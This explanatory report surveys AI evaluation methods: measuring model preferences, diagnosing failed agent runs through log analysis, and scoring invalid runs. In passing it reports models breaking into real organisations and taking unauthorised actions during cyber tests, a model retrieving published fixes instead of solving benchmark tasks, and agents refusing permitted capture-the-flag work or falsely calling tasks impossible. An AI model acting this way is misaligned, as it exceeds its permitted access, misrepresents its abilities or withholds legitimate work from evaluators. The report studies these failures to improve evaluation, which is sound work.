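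Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, favoured one action by about 80 to 20 even in ambiguous scenarios. But Scherrer and colleagues left out invalid answers and recorded 50 per cent if a question form produced no valid answer, so a model that refuses to answer looks undecided.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested what models do when they aren't forced to choose. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, ten had used prompts designed to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues kept the four options but left out the wording that forced a choice. Four of their ten models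 then never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for 76 per cent of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, the model stressed in 95 that it couldn't express an opinion and gave arguments for both sides in 63, but refused to answer in only six.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition shifted the other way. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees with any statement, not only which political views it expresses.

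Small changes of wording mattered too. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0, further left. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the questionnaire on similar grounds, citing Rozado's 2024 finding that models leaned in the same direction across different political tests. Such tests may therefore be able to measure the direction of a model's lean even when they can't measure its exact position.

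These models are old, but forced choices still hide a lot of neutrality in newer ones. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, so the share of neutral answers might be lower for concrete outcomes like a kayak and a horse.

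Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of 16 values, based on abstract questions, with its choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, which the team left out of the ranking. The model's forced choices in the dilemmas therefore agreed better with the preferences it expressed when it could have answered neutrally. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

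Evaluators can also try to change a model's preference and check whether the measurement changes too. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions about tact. The model is told how many stars a speaker would secretly give a friend's cake, and picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases. From these choices, the team estimated the weight a model puts on being informative, on being kind and on how the speaker comes across. Telling models to be informative or kind shifted these weights in predictable ways, and by more than the same instructions had shifted people's. This is evidence that the questions measure what they are meant to, but also that one line in a prompt can change the result substantially.

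### Separating the model from the instrument

None of these comparisons shows how much of a measured preference comes from the instrument. Evaluators can estimate this with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The evaluator varies several conditions at once, then estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from each condition and from their combinations.

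Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to questions about what models prefer for themselves. Earlier studies had disagreed about how coherent models' preferences are. Hung cites a study by Mikaelson and colleagues that found coherent preferences in only 10.4 per cent of its combinations of model and category, whereas Mazeika and colleagues reported high coherence. The studies had used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which difference explained the disagreement.

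Hung gave the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models and varied only the instrument, here meaning the prompt format and its scoring. The outcomes included shutdown, human oversight and memory across conversations. There were five instruments:

- the forced choice used by Mazeika and colleagues
- a game in which the model collects points until the cost attached to them gets too high, with the cost in numbers
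- the same game with the cost in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another
- a question asking the model to predict its own next choice

Hung repeated each measurement five times. The study took 11,528 calls to the models, 128 of them for an interview that produced no scores. Three models had gaps in their results, so the main analysis covers the other five. It divides the variance as follows:

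| Source | What it reflects | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Ranking shared by all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | Ranking that changes with the instrument in the same way for every model | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | What is particular to a model on every instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | What is particular to a model on one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
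| Residual | Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The model-specific signal is the sum of the third and fourth variances. The share of it that changes with the instrument is 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6 per cent. Noise alone would make some of the signal appear to change with the instrument. Hung estimated how much by simulating 200 studies of the same size in which a single ranking determined each model's answers on all five instruments. The share was at most 36.5 per cent in 95 per cent of the simulations and never exceeded 44.2 per cent.

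The generalizability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in the models' measured profiles would carry over to a new set of instruments and repeats. For *I* instruments and *R* repeats, it is

G = V(model × outcome)/[V(model × outcome) + V(model × instrument × outcome)/I + V(residual)/(I × R)]

With the published figures, this gives

G = 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279/0.0803 = 0.348

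For one instrument used once, the coefficient is only 0.051. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378. Doubling the number of instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

### Weak points in Hung's study

The share of usable answers differed greatly between models:

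| Model | Valid | Refused | Malformed | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 3.6% |
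| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 7.2% |

"Other" covers evasive or hedged answers and technical errors. The format also affected refusals. Of the answers to the direct question about exchange rates, 71.9 per cent were valid, compared with 92.3 per cent for the points game with costs in words.

Hung's method requires a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat, so the main analysis excludes Hermes, Claude and Llama, which have missing scores. The scores are not missing at random, so the results may not apply to models that often refuse. Llama's exclusion was probably avoidable, because it lacks about five of 375 scores and mixed-effects models like those in the NIST report can handle incomplete data.

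The 87.6 per cent also concerns only what sets models apart from each other. If every model ranked shutdown last on every instrument, that would count as a shared ranking and wouldn't enter the calculation. Someone who claims that a particular model prefers one outcome to another, whatever other models do, should include the shared ranking. The corresponding coefficient adds the outcome variance to the signal and the instrument × outcome variance to the error:

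(0.0279 + 0.1883)/[0.0279 + 0.1883 + (0.1963 + 0.3124)/5 + 0.3279/25] = 0.65

With one instrument and five repeats, it would be 0.27. A single instrument is therefore a poor basis for either kind of claim, but averaging over five instruments supports claims about one model considerably better than you would expect from the figure of 0.348.

The estimate of 38 instruments is uncertain because the existing five are not independent. The forced choice and the prediction of the next choice ranked outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points games also agreed well (0.86). The forced choice and the points game with numbers were almost uncorrelated (0.01), but they may measure different things. In the points game, for instance, a model is told to collect as many points as possible, so its score partly depends on how strictly it follows instructions.

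Before running the study, Hung predicted that all ten correlations between instruments would be positive, but two were negative. Both involved the points game with costs in words. The original had only an unfavourable wording, so Hung wrote the favourable one. Hung considers a real disagreement more likely but can't rule out a sign error. An error affecting only some of the outcomes is more plausible than one affecting the whole game, because correcting the whole game would turn its correlation of 0.86 with the other points game into −0.86. The main result doesn't depend on this game, because leaving out any one instrument still gives a share of between 81 and 93 per cent.

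Hung also wrote the prompts for the exchange-rate question and the prediction task, and six of the 15 outcomes. The study was part of a short research sprint. All the calls ran within 102 minutes, in one language and through one service, and a planned behavioural test was never built. The finding that the instrument matters a great deal is fairly secure, but the exact percentage needs replication.

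Some outcomes gave much more stable results than others. The coefficient for each outcome measures how consistently the instruments distinguish the models from each other on that outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for receiving criticism, 0.746 for the properties of a successor model and 0.624 for engaging work. All other outcomes were below 0.50. These estimates are rough because there were only five models, and the highest ones are probably inflated by chance.

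The coefficient was zero for four outcomes: deletion of a model's weights, a reduction in its computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. This means the instruments detected no stable differences between models on these outcomes, not that models are indifferent to them. Two of the outcomes already matter in practice, because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and lets some of its models end distressing conversations.

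### Tests of price, scope and income

Economists have long had to judge answers they can't check. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people how they would vote on, say, a plan for cleaner rivers that would raise their taxes. A clean river has no market price to check the answers against, but economic theory predicts how they should change when the question changes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose testing language models the same way.

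Researchers gave six models a published survey about water quality in the Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model had to advise a household of four whether to vote for a plan that carried an annual tax for five years. The questions combined three levels of improvement, three regions, three household incomes and ten taxes from $20 to $3,000. Each model answered every combination ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes. Because the model is acting as an adviser, an inconsistent answer counts as a mistake rather than an odd personal taste. For example, an adviser shouldn't recommend paying less for a plan that includes everything in another plan and more.

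Alexander and Kling took a model's willingness to pay to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. They then tested three predictions:

- Price: yes votes should become rarer as the tax rises.
- Scope: a plan that includes everything in a smaller plan should be worth at least as much.
- Income: willingness to pay should rise with household income.

The price test and one of the scope tests separated the models most clearly:

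| Model | Do yes votes fall as the tax rises? | Is the whole region worth at least as much as the local area within it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No, 100% yes at $3,000 | Too little response to price to judge |
| GPT-4o mini | Barely, 87% yes at $3,000 | Too little response to price to judge |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clearly only for a distant area | Not always |
| GPT-4o | Clearly only for a distant area | Not always |
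| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes, to 0% at $3,000 | Yes, whenever scored |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes, to 8% at $3,000 | Yes, whenever scored |

The first column of results is for an income of $75,000. In five of eight comparisons across Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the model valued the whole region less than the local area. The income test was less revealing because it was easy to pass. Willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons, but at an income of $200,000 it was often above the highest tax in the survey.

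The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes". Alexander and Kling haven't yet tried the reverse order, so a bias towards one answer or position may explain why some models voted yes at nearly any price.

The models did worse when the researchers changed the question format. When asked for the highest acceptable tax, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically gave figures between $575 and $1,650, even though it had voted yes to $3,000 every time for a household with a lower income. Its figures were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before answering.

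*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests agreement between formats more strictly, using models that estimate, from a written description, what another person wants. If a model estimates that one offer is worth $900 to that person and another is worth $700, it should also estimate that $200 would compensate them for getting the second instead of the first. The paper concludes that models' judgements are not consistent in this way.

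At an income of $75,000, even the two newest models in Alexander and Kling's study put a higher value on cleaner water than people did. Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. The human answers are uncertain too, so this gap doesn't prove the models wrong.

The theoretical tests can't show whether a model's valuations are right. Suppose a model follows a rule of thumb in which a basic improvement to the local area is worth 2 per cent of household income, the same improvement to a distant area is worth half as much, and every extra benefit adds something. For a household with an income of $75,000, the basic local improvement is worth $1,500, and the model passes the tests of price, scope and income. If the rule used 0.2 per cent instead, the value would be $150 and the model would still pass, although at most one of the two values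 can be right.

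## How do evaluators tell a failed run from a failed model?

When a model fails a task that has a right answer, the evaluator needs to know why before treating the failure as evidence of low ability. In a capture-the-flag security exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string called the flag. A model that doesn't know how to attack the system will fail, but so will a capable model if the practice system never started.

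### Five causes of failure

The cause may lie in the model, the environment it works in, the company that serves it, the grader or the evaluator's own set-up:

| Cause | Examples | Typical symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Wrong answer, ignored format | The tools respond normally, but the model misreads their output or the instructions |
| Environment | Dead sandbox, missing program, network error | "Command not found" or a lost connection, whichever model takes that step |
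| Provider | Truncated or slow responses, a filter that blocks requests | Replies that stop mid-sentence, policy warnings, more failures at busy hours |
| Grader | A right answer marked wrong | The reference solution fails, or stronger models fail the item more often than weaker ones |
| Evaluator's set-up | Instructions cut short, wrong description of a tool, wrong token limit | The model asks for information it should already have, or many runs stop at the same length |

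These symptoms are only clues. "Command not found" may mean that the evaluator forgot to install a program, or that the model tried to run one that doesn't exist. A model that seems to ignore instructions may have received contradictory ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the harness's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible.

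A faulty set-up can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Internet access is risky even when evaluators grant it deliberately. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs that allowed internet access.

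### Memory limits, token budgets and weak tools

Some failures have no single cause. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed a sandbox as soon as it exceeded that amount. As many as 6 per cent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

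Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all:

| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | Rose by about 2 points, within the noise |
| From three times the recommended amount to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

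Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising it further made the test easier. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the almost 4-point gain. The rest probably came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

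A crash from a brief spike in memory use is best attributed to the environment. If the model had information about the limit but used an approach that needed far more memory, the failure counts against the model. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cutoff, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

Time and token limits raise the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of tokens used, up to 50 million. If many runs end at a token limit, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher without being able to solve harder problems.

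Tools that work badly are harder to classify than tools that crash. If a browsing tool fails to display an important part of one website, an evaluator could add special code for that site. In its 2024 guidelines, METR advised against treating such a failure as an ordinary bug, because such a fix can tailor the agent to the test without making it better at browsing.

### METR's real, spurious and trade-off failures

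METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them, not by who caused them. The guidelines were meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the concern is what a model could do if someone stole or adapted it.

| Type | Meaning | Example | What to do if it appears in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | A small fix would work on almost any set of tasks | An ethical refusal, or software that cuts off the instructions | Fix the cause and rerun, correct the mistake and continue from there, or count the run as a success |
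| Real | No obvious fix | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to reduce such failures on practice tasks |
| Trade-off | An easy fix for these tasks may cause problems on others | Checking each step so carefully that the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or work on it in the practice tasks and leave what remains as a failure |

METR calls a refusal a spurious failure, even though it comes from the model, because a little further training would probably remove it. This label is appropriate only when the test measures capability.

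METR also gave three signs that a bad habit is spurious: an attentive person without specialist knowledge can spot and correct it, GPT-4 can be trained to recognise it, and the model keeps erring in the same direction, for example by always assuming that a task is easier than it is. METR described the whole scheme as informed guesswork that it had not tested by experiment.

The guidelines warn evaluators not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the score, and treat a significant drop as evidence of gaming. That safeguard suits a developer who would benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A company advertising a coding product has the opposite incentive, so its evaluators need to guard against exclusions that raise the score.

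In 2024 METR applied the scheme to GPT-4o, which it had tested on 77 tasks with ten runs each. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51 per cent) as spurious, 68 (45 per cent) as real and 6 (4 per cent) as trade-offs. The most common mistakes were bad reasoning (43 runs), bad plans (25) and submitting an answer too early (18).

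The 51 per cent were the agent's own mistakes, not faults in the test, and METR thought further training or better software could remove them. Errors unrelated to the agent affected fewer than 3 per cent of all runs, and METR excluded those runs from the scores.

METR also tried correcting one type of mistake, in which the agent jumps to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning doesn't support. It took ten failed runs, returned each to the point of the mistake, sampled several new actions and continued with the first that avoided the error. Four of the ten then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating an action until they ran out of tokens. Counting all of these spurious failures as successes would therefore have overstated the agent's performance. Even the four successes may overstate the benefit, because some of those runs might have succeeded on a fresh attempt without the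 correction.

### From reading failures to searching thousands of transcripts

People can read 152 transcripts, but large evaluations now produce thousands. In October 2025, UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The success rates looked unremarkable, with newer models generally solving more tasks.

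UK AISI found a problem with a model it calls B4 by looking at the lengths of its transcripts. About 30 per cent of them were around 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically sent these messages through the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It did not engage with the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts, so those attempts gave no evidence about whether it could solve the tasks.

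Other models refused less openly. They stopped using their tools after a while and declared the task impossible, asked for help or gave the user instructions. UK AISI found a usage-policy flag in 31 per cent of the transcripts from another model, B5. It could not tell from these data how many more tasks the models would have solved if they had not refused.

Evaluators also use failed runs to repair the tasks. When METR revised its task suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat.

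### Log analysis in seven steps

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) turned such practices into a standard procedure. The team included people from UK AISI, METR and CAISI. Log analysis means converting the long records of runs into data that an evaluator can count and compare. The paper's example uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks.

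1. *Define the purpose.* The team wanted to know whether the Cybench results were valid. Ten runs at each task gave 400 runs, each with up to 2.5 million tokens and unlimited guesses at the flag.
2. *Prepare a database.* They combined logs from several capture-the-flag evaluations, put them in one format and removed empty and incomplete runs. This left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. *Explore the logs.* Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the low-scoring runs. Some agents had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others in different words.
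4. *Refine the question.* "Can we trust the results?" became "Are refusals causing the failures?", with a list of signs of open and indirect refusal.
5. *Develop a scanner.* A scanner is a program or language model that looks for a pattern in logs. Theirs was a language model that sorted whole transcripts into four groups: no refusal, some refusal followed by useful progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. In early trials it sometimes began solving the task instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified its prompt.
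6. *Validate the scanner.* They compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts, and 99 per cent matched.
7. *Use the results.* They compared refusals across models. An evaluator could also rerun the affected tasks or test whether refusals predict failure.

The example is more useful for showing how the method works than for its measurements. The paper says the team validated GPT-5 as the scanner, but gives the accuracy for Sonnet 4. It also describes the validation set as a quarter of the data, although 400 of 1,247 is about a third.

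Two of the team's choices would make faults in the environment harder for an evaluator to find. The team removed incomplete runs, which excludes many of the crashes. After seeing some agents blame the sandbox, it also broadened indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable. Such an agent is sometimes right, so the evaluator should run the reference solution in the same sandbox before calling the response a refusal.

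How much of a transcript a scanner should read depends on the question. UK AISI got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time. Dubois and colleagues scanned whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task, which a scanner can't detect from one message.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't trust an agent's score without analysing its logs, because a pass or fail doesn't show how the agent got there, whether its method would work outside the test or whether it did something dangerous along the way. They collected cases in which logs changed the interpretation of a score. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 per cent. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, overly strict ranges for numerical answers underestimated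 Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17 per cent. On a cybersecurity test, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10 per cent.

They also examined 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

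- nine expected the agent to break the airline's written policy
- eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions
- eight had database or grading errors

Without these tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding in all five runs) rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, which implies an average of 1.6 per cent on the 25 removed tasks. Removing low-scoring tasks always raises the average, even if the tasks are sound, so the rise alone doesn't prove that they were faulty. A separate review by Amazon researchers is better evidence. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the same 25. Language models used as reviewers flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25.

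Reading the logs can reveal benchmark faults that checks before release miss. Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that designers should just build better benchmarks, but reply that designers can't foresee every route an agent will take through a long task. In one case, agents found, in the code's later history, the repair they were supposed to write. The reply is convincing for surprises like this, but weaker for many of the τ-bench faults, such as a passenger's name that didn't match the database, which a careful check before release could have found.

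Another objection to log analysis is that a language model that reads the logs needs checking too, and that reading them costs money. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. The excess flags on τ-bench show that people still have to check the results.

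### Silent failures

Some runs fail silently, without the error message that a crash usually leaves, and the resulting low score looks like low ability. METR's guidelines give the example of agent software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. The model then attempts the task with incomplete instructions, while every part of the system appears to work.

UK AISI counted tokens and found a possible silent failure that success rates alone would not have revealed. It had set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models, but one developer's models used hardly any reasoning tokens. The setting may not have worked as intended, or it may have worked and the models still reasoned very little.

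Degraded serving is especially hard to detect because the evaluator can't see inside the provider's systems. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect formally. Evaluators can spread runs over several days and repeat a few control items throughout. If the control scores fall at the same time as the main scores, the provider's systems are probably the cause.

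A small pilot run can expose many silent failures before the full evaluation. The evaluator reads each transcript from start to finish and checks that the model received the whole task, that its tools returned sensible output and that its settings took effect. If a fault affects a share *f* of runs independently, the chance that a pilot of *n* runs includes at least one affected run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

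If a fault affects 30 per cent of runs, a pilot of ten runs has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one affected run. If the fault affects only 6 per cent of runs, the chance falls to 46 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 50 runs. A fault confined to one task may not appear in a pilot that omits that task.

Comparing results with published scores can catch faults that aren't apparent in individual transcripts. Anthropic noticed its memory problem partly because its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. A match is weaker evidence that an evaluation is sound than a mismatch is that something is wrong, because two faults can cancel out or both laboratories can make the same mistake. A new model has no published scores, so METR recommends first running the whole procedure on a reference model whose approximate ability is known. METR also suggests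 checking how success varies with task difficulty. Frequent failures on the easiest tasks may indicate a problem with the model's tools or prompts, and occasional successes on very hard tasks may mean that a model can pass them with a lucky guess.

Silent errors can also raise scores. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a regularization mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons. The mistake was in the analysis of the results, so reading transcripts would not have revealed it.

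### The bias from reading only failed runs

Evaluators tend to look for faults in runs that scored badly. Under METR's 2024 protocol, they were to read every run that scored below the maximum, and UK AISI's first manual review covered only failures. This approach can reveal where a capable model lost points because of a faulty test, but it can't find runs that were wrongly scored as successes.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, but faults in the test cause ten of these successes to be marked as failures and ten of its failures to be marked as passes. It still scores 50. An evaluator who reviews only the runs marked as failures will correct the ten wrongly marked successes and raise the score to 60, which is less accurate than the original score.

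False successes can be common. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used an agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro. It reports that in 63 per cent of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

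The score fell by 14 points under the restrictions, although the runs that had retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points. The model could apparently solve many of these tasks without looking up the answer. A false success is therefore a reason to discard the run as evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The restrictions may also have hindered some legitimate work, such as reading documentation online.

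Dubois and colleagues recommend reading both passes and failures, especially passes that took suspiciously few steps. In a comparison of models, each model's runs need the same review. A developer who investigates every failure of its own model but counts its competitor's failures without checking them will widen its lead, even if each correction is justified.

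## How should failed and invalid runs enter the score?

### Two models and three rules

After reading the logs and identifying the invalid runs, an evaluator must decide how to count them, and that decision can change which model ranks first. In a hypothetical example, two models are each run 100 times. Model A passes 60 runs and fails 40. Model B passes 55 and fails 25, and the other 20 are invalid because of crashed sandboxes and similar faults.

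| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude invalid runs | 60/100 = 60% | 55/80 = 68.8% | B |
| Count invalid runs as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 55/100 = 55% | A |
| Report bounds | 60% | 55% to 75% | Undecided |

Counting invalid runs as failures gives the share of planned runs that ended in a confirmed success. A customer whose requests run into the same crashes would want this number, because they can expect 55 finished jobs from 100 requests. It is a poor measure of B's ability, since no model can succeed in a sandbox that never starts.

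Excluding the invalid runs gives the success rate among runs that received a verdict. People usually read this rate as an estimate of what B would have scored if every run had been valid. That is correct only if the 20 invalid runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 80.

The bounds need no assumption about the lost runs:

lower bound = passes/planned runs

upper bound = (passes + invalid runs)/planned runs

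B's score would have been 55 per cent if all 20 lost runs had failed and 75 per cent if all had passed. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of runs without a verdict. B would tie with A if five of the 20 lost runs had passed, so B ranks higher only if its success rate on those runs would have been above 25 per cent. The logs may contain evidence about what that rate would have been.

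Counting invalid runs as failures is cautious if a company wants to claim that its product works well. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the cautious figure is the upper bound, which counts invalid runs as successes. In a comparison between models, counting invalid runs as failures isn't cautious, because it favours whichever model had fewer invalid runs.

Bounds can be too wide to be useful, but only when the evaluation lost many runs. If 2 per cent of runs are invalid, the bounds are two points apart, which is much less than the sampling error on 100 runs. If the evaluator can defend a narrower assumption, such as that between 40 and 80 per cent of B's lost runs would have passed, the range shrinks to 63 to 71 per cent.

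Sampling error widens the range beyond the bounds. With 100 runs, a 95 per cent interval around B's lower bound extends down to about 45 per cent, and an interval around its upper bound extends up to about 83 per cent. A larger test reduces the sampling error but not the distance between the bounds. After 10,000 runs with the same rate of loss, B's bounds would still be 55 and 75 per cent.

### When exclusion is harmless and when it isn't

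Statisticians divide missing data into three kinds according to what the loss depends on. Suppose a power cut kills 20 of B's 100 runs, regardless of the task or what the model was doing. These runs are *missing completely at random*. The other 80 are a random sample of the 100, so excluding the lost runs makes the score less precise but does not bias it. The interval around 68.8 per cent is ±10.2 points with 80 runs and would have been ±9.1 with 100.

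Runs may also be missing for reasons the evaluator has recorded. For example, a model that passes 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones scores 60 per cent on a test with 50 of each. If the hard tasks need larger sandboxes and 20 of those sandboxes crash before the model starts, the model passes 45 of the 50 easy tasks and 9 of the 30 remaining hard ones. Its score rises to 54/80, or 67.5 per cent, because the remaining tasks are easier on average.

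The evaluator can correct this by computing the score separately for easy and hard tasks and giving each group its original weight:

0.5 × 45/50 + 0.5 × 9/30 = 0.45 + 0.15 = 60 per cent

Statisticians call this case *missing at random*, although the loss isn't random. The term means that among tasks of the same recorded type, whether a run is lost is unrelated to whether it would have passed. Mixed models like those in the NIST report on statistical models make a similar correction item by item, under the same assumption.

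When two models take the same tasks, the evaluator can also compare them on the tasks that both completed. Suppose the 100 runs in the first example were each on a different task, and A passed only 4 of the 20 tasks on which B's runs were invalid. Those tasks were hard, and B led because they were left out of its score but counted in A's. On the other 80, A passed 56, or 70 per cent, slightly more than B's 68.8 per cent.

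Runs that are *missing because of the outcome*, which statisticians call missing not at random, are the most troublesome. A model that can't solve a task may keep trying until its programs fill the memory and the sandbox crashes, while a model that can solve it finishes early. Suppose 50 of 100 runs would succeed and 50 would fail, but 20 of the failing runs crash. Excluding the crashes gives a score of 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. If 20 of the successful runs crashed instead, the score would be 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. Reweighting doesn't help here, because the completed runs don't show how the lost ones would have ended.

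The same error message can belong to any of the three kinds, so the evaluator has to look at when and where the runs broke. The model can't have caused a sandbox failure that happened before its first command, although the loss may still depend on the task. It could well have caused a crash that happened after an hour of work. If one model loses far more runs than another on the same machines, that also suggests the losses are connected to its behaviour.

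How much a lost run matters depends on how the evaluator combines repeated runs. Suppose an item counts as solved if at least one of five runs succeeds, and one run crashes. If any of the other four succeeded, the item is solved regardless of the crash. If all four failed, the item is undecided. If an item instead counts as solved only when all five runs succeed, the crash matters only if the other four succeeded. The evaluator can therefore bound either measure item by item, and the bounds are often narrower than the share of lost runs would suggest.

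### The bias from retries

Evaluators often repeat crashed runs until each one finishes. The final table then has no gaps, but the bias may remain. Suppose again that half of a model's attempts succeed and that 40 per cent of the failing attempts crash. Each attempt then has three possible results:

| Result of an attempt | Probability | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.5 | Recorded as a pass |
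| Failure without a crash | 0.3 | Recorded as a failure |
| Failure with a crash | 0.2 | Discarded and repeated |

The model passes on its first attempt with probability 0.5, after one crash with probability 0.2 × 0.5, after two with probability 0.2² × 0.5, and so on. The sum of this series is

0.5/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5 per cent

This is the same result as excluding the crashes, but coverage is now 100 per cent, so readers cannot tell from it that any runs crashed. In effect, the model gets another attempt after some of its failures but never after a success. If the evaluator allows only one retry, 60 per cent of runs pass, 36 per cent fail and 4 per cent crash twice. Excluding that 4 per cent gives a pass rate of 62.5 per cent again.

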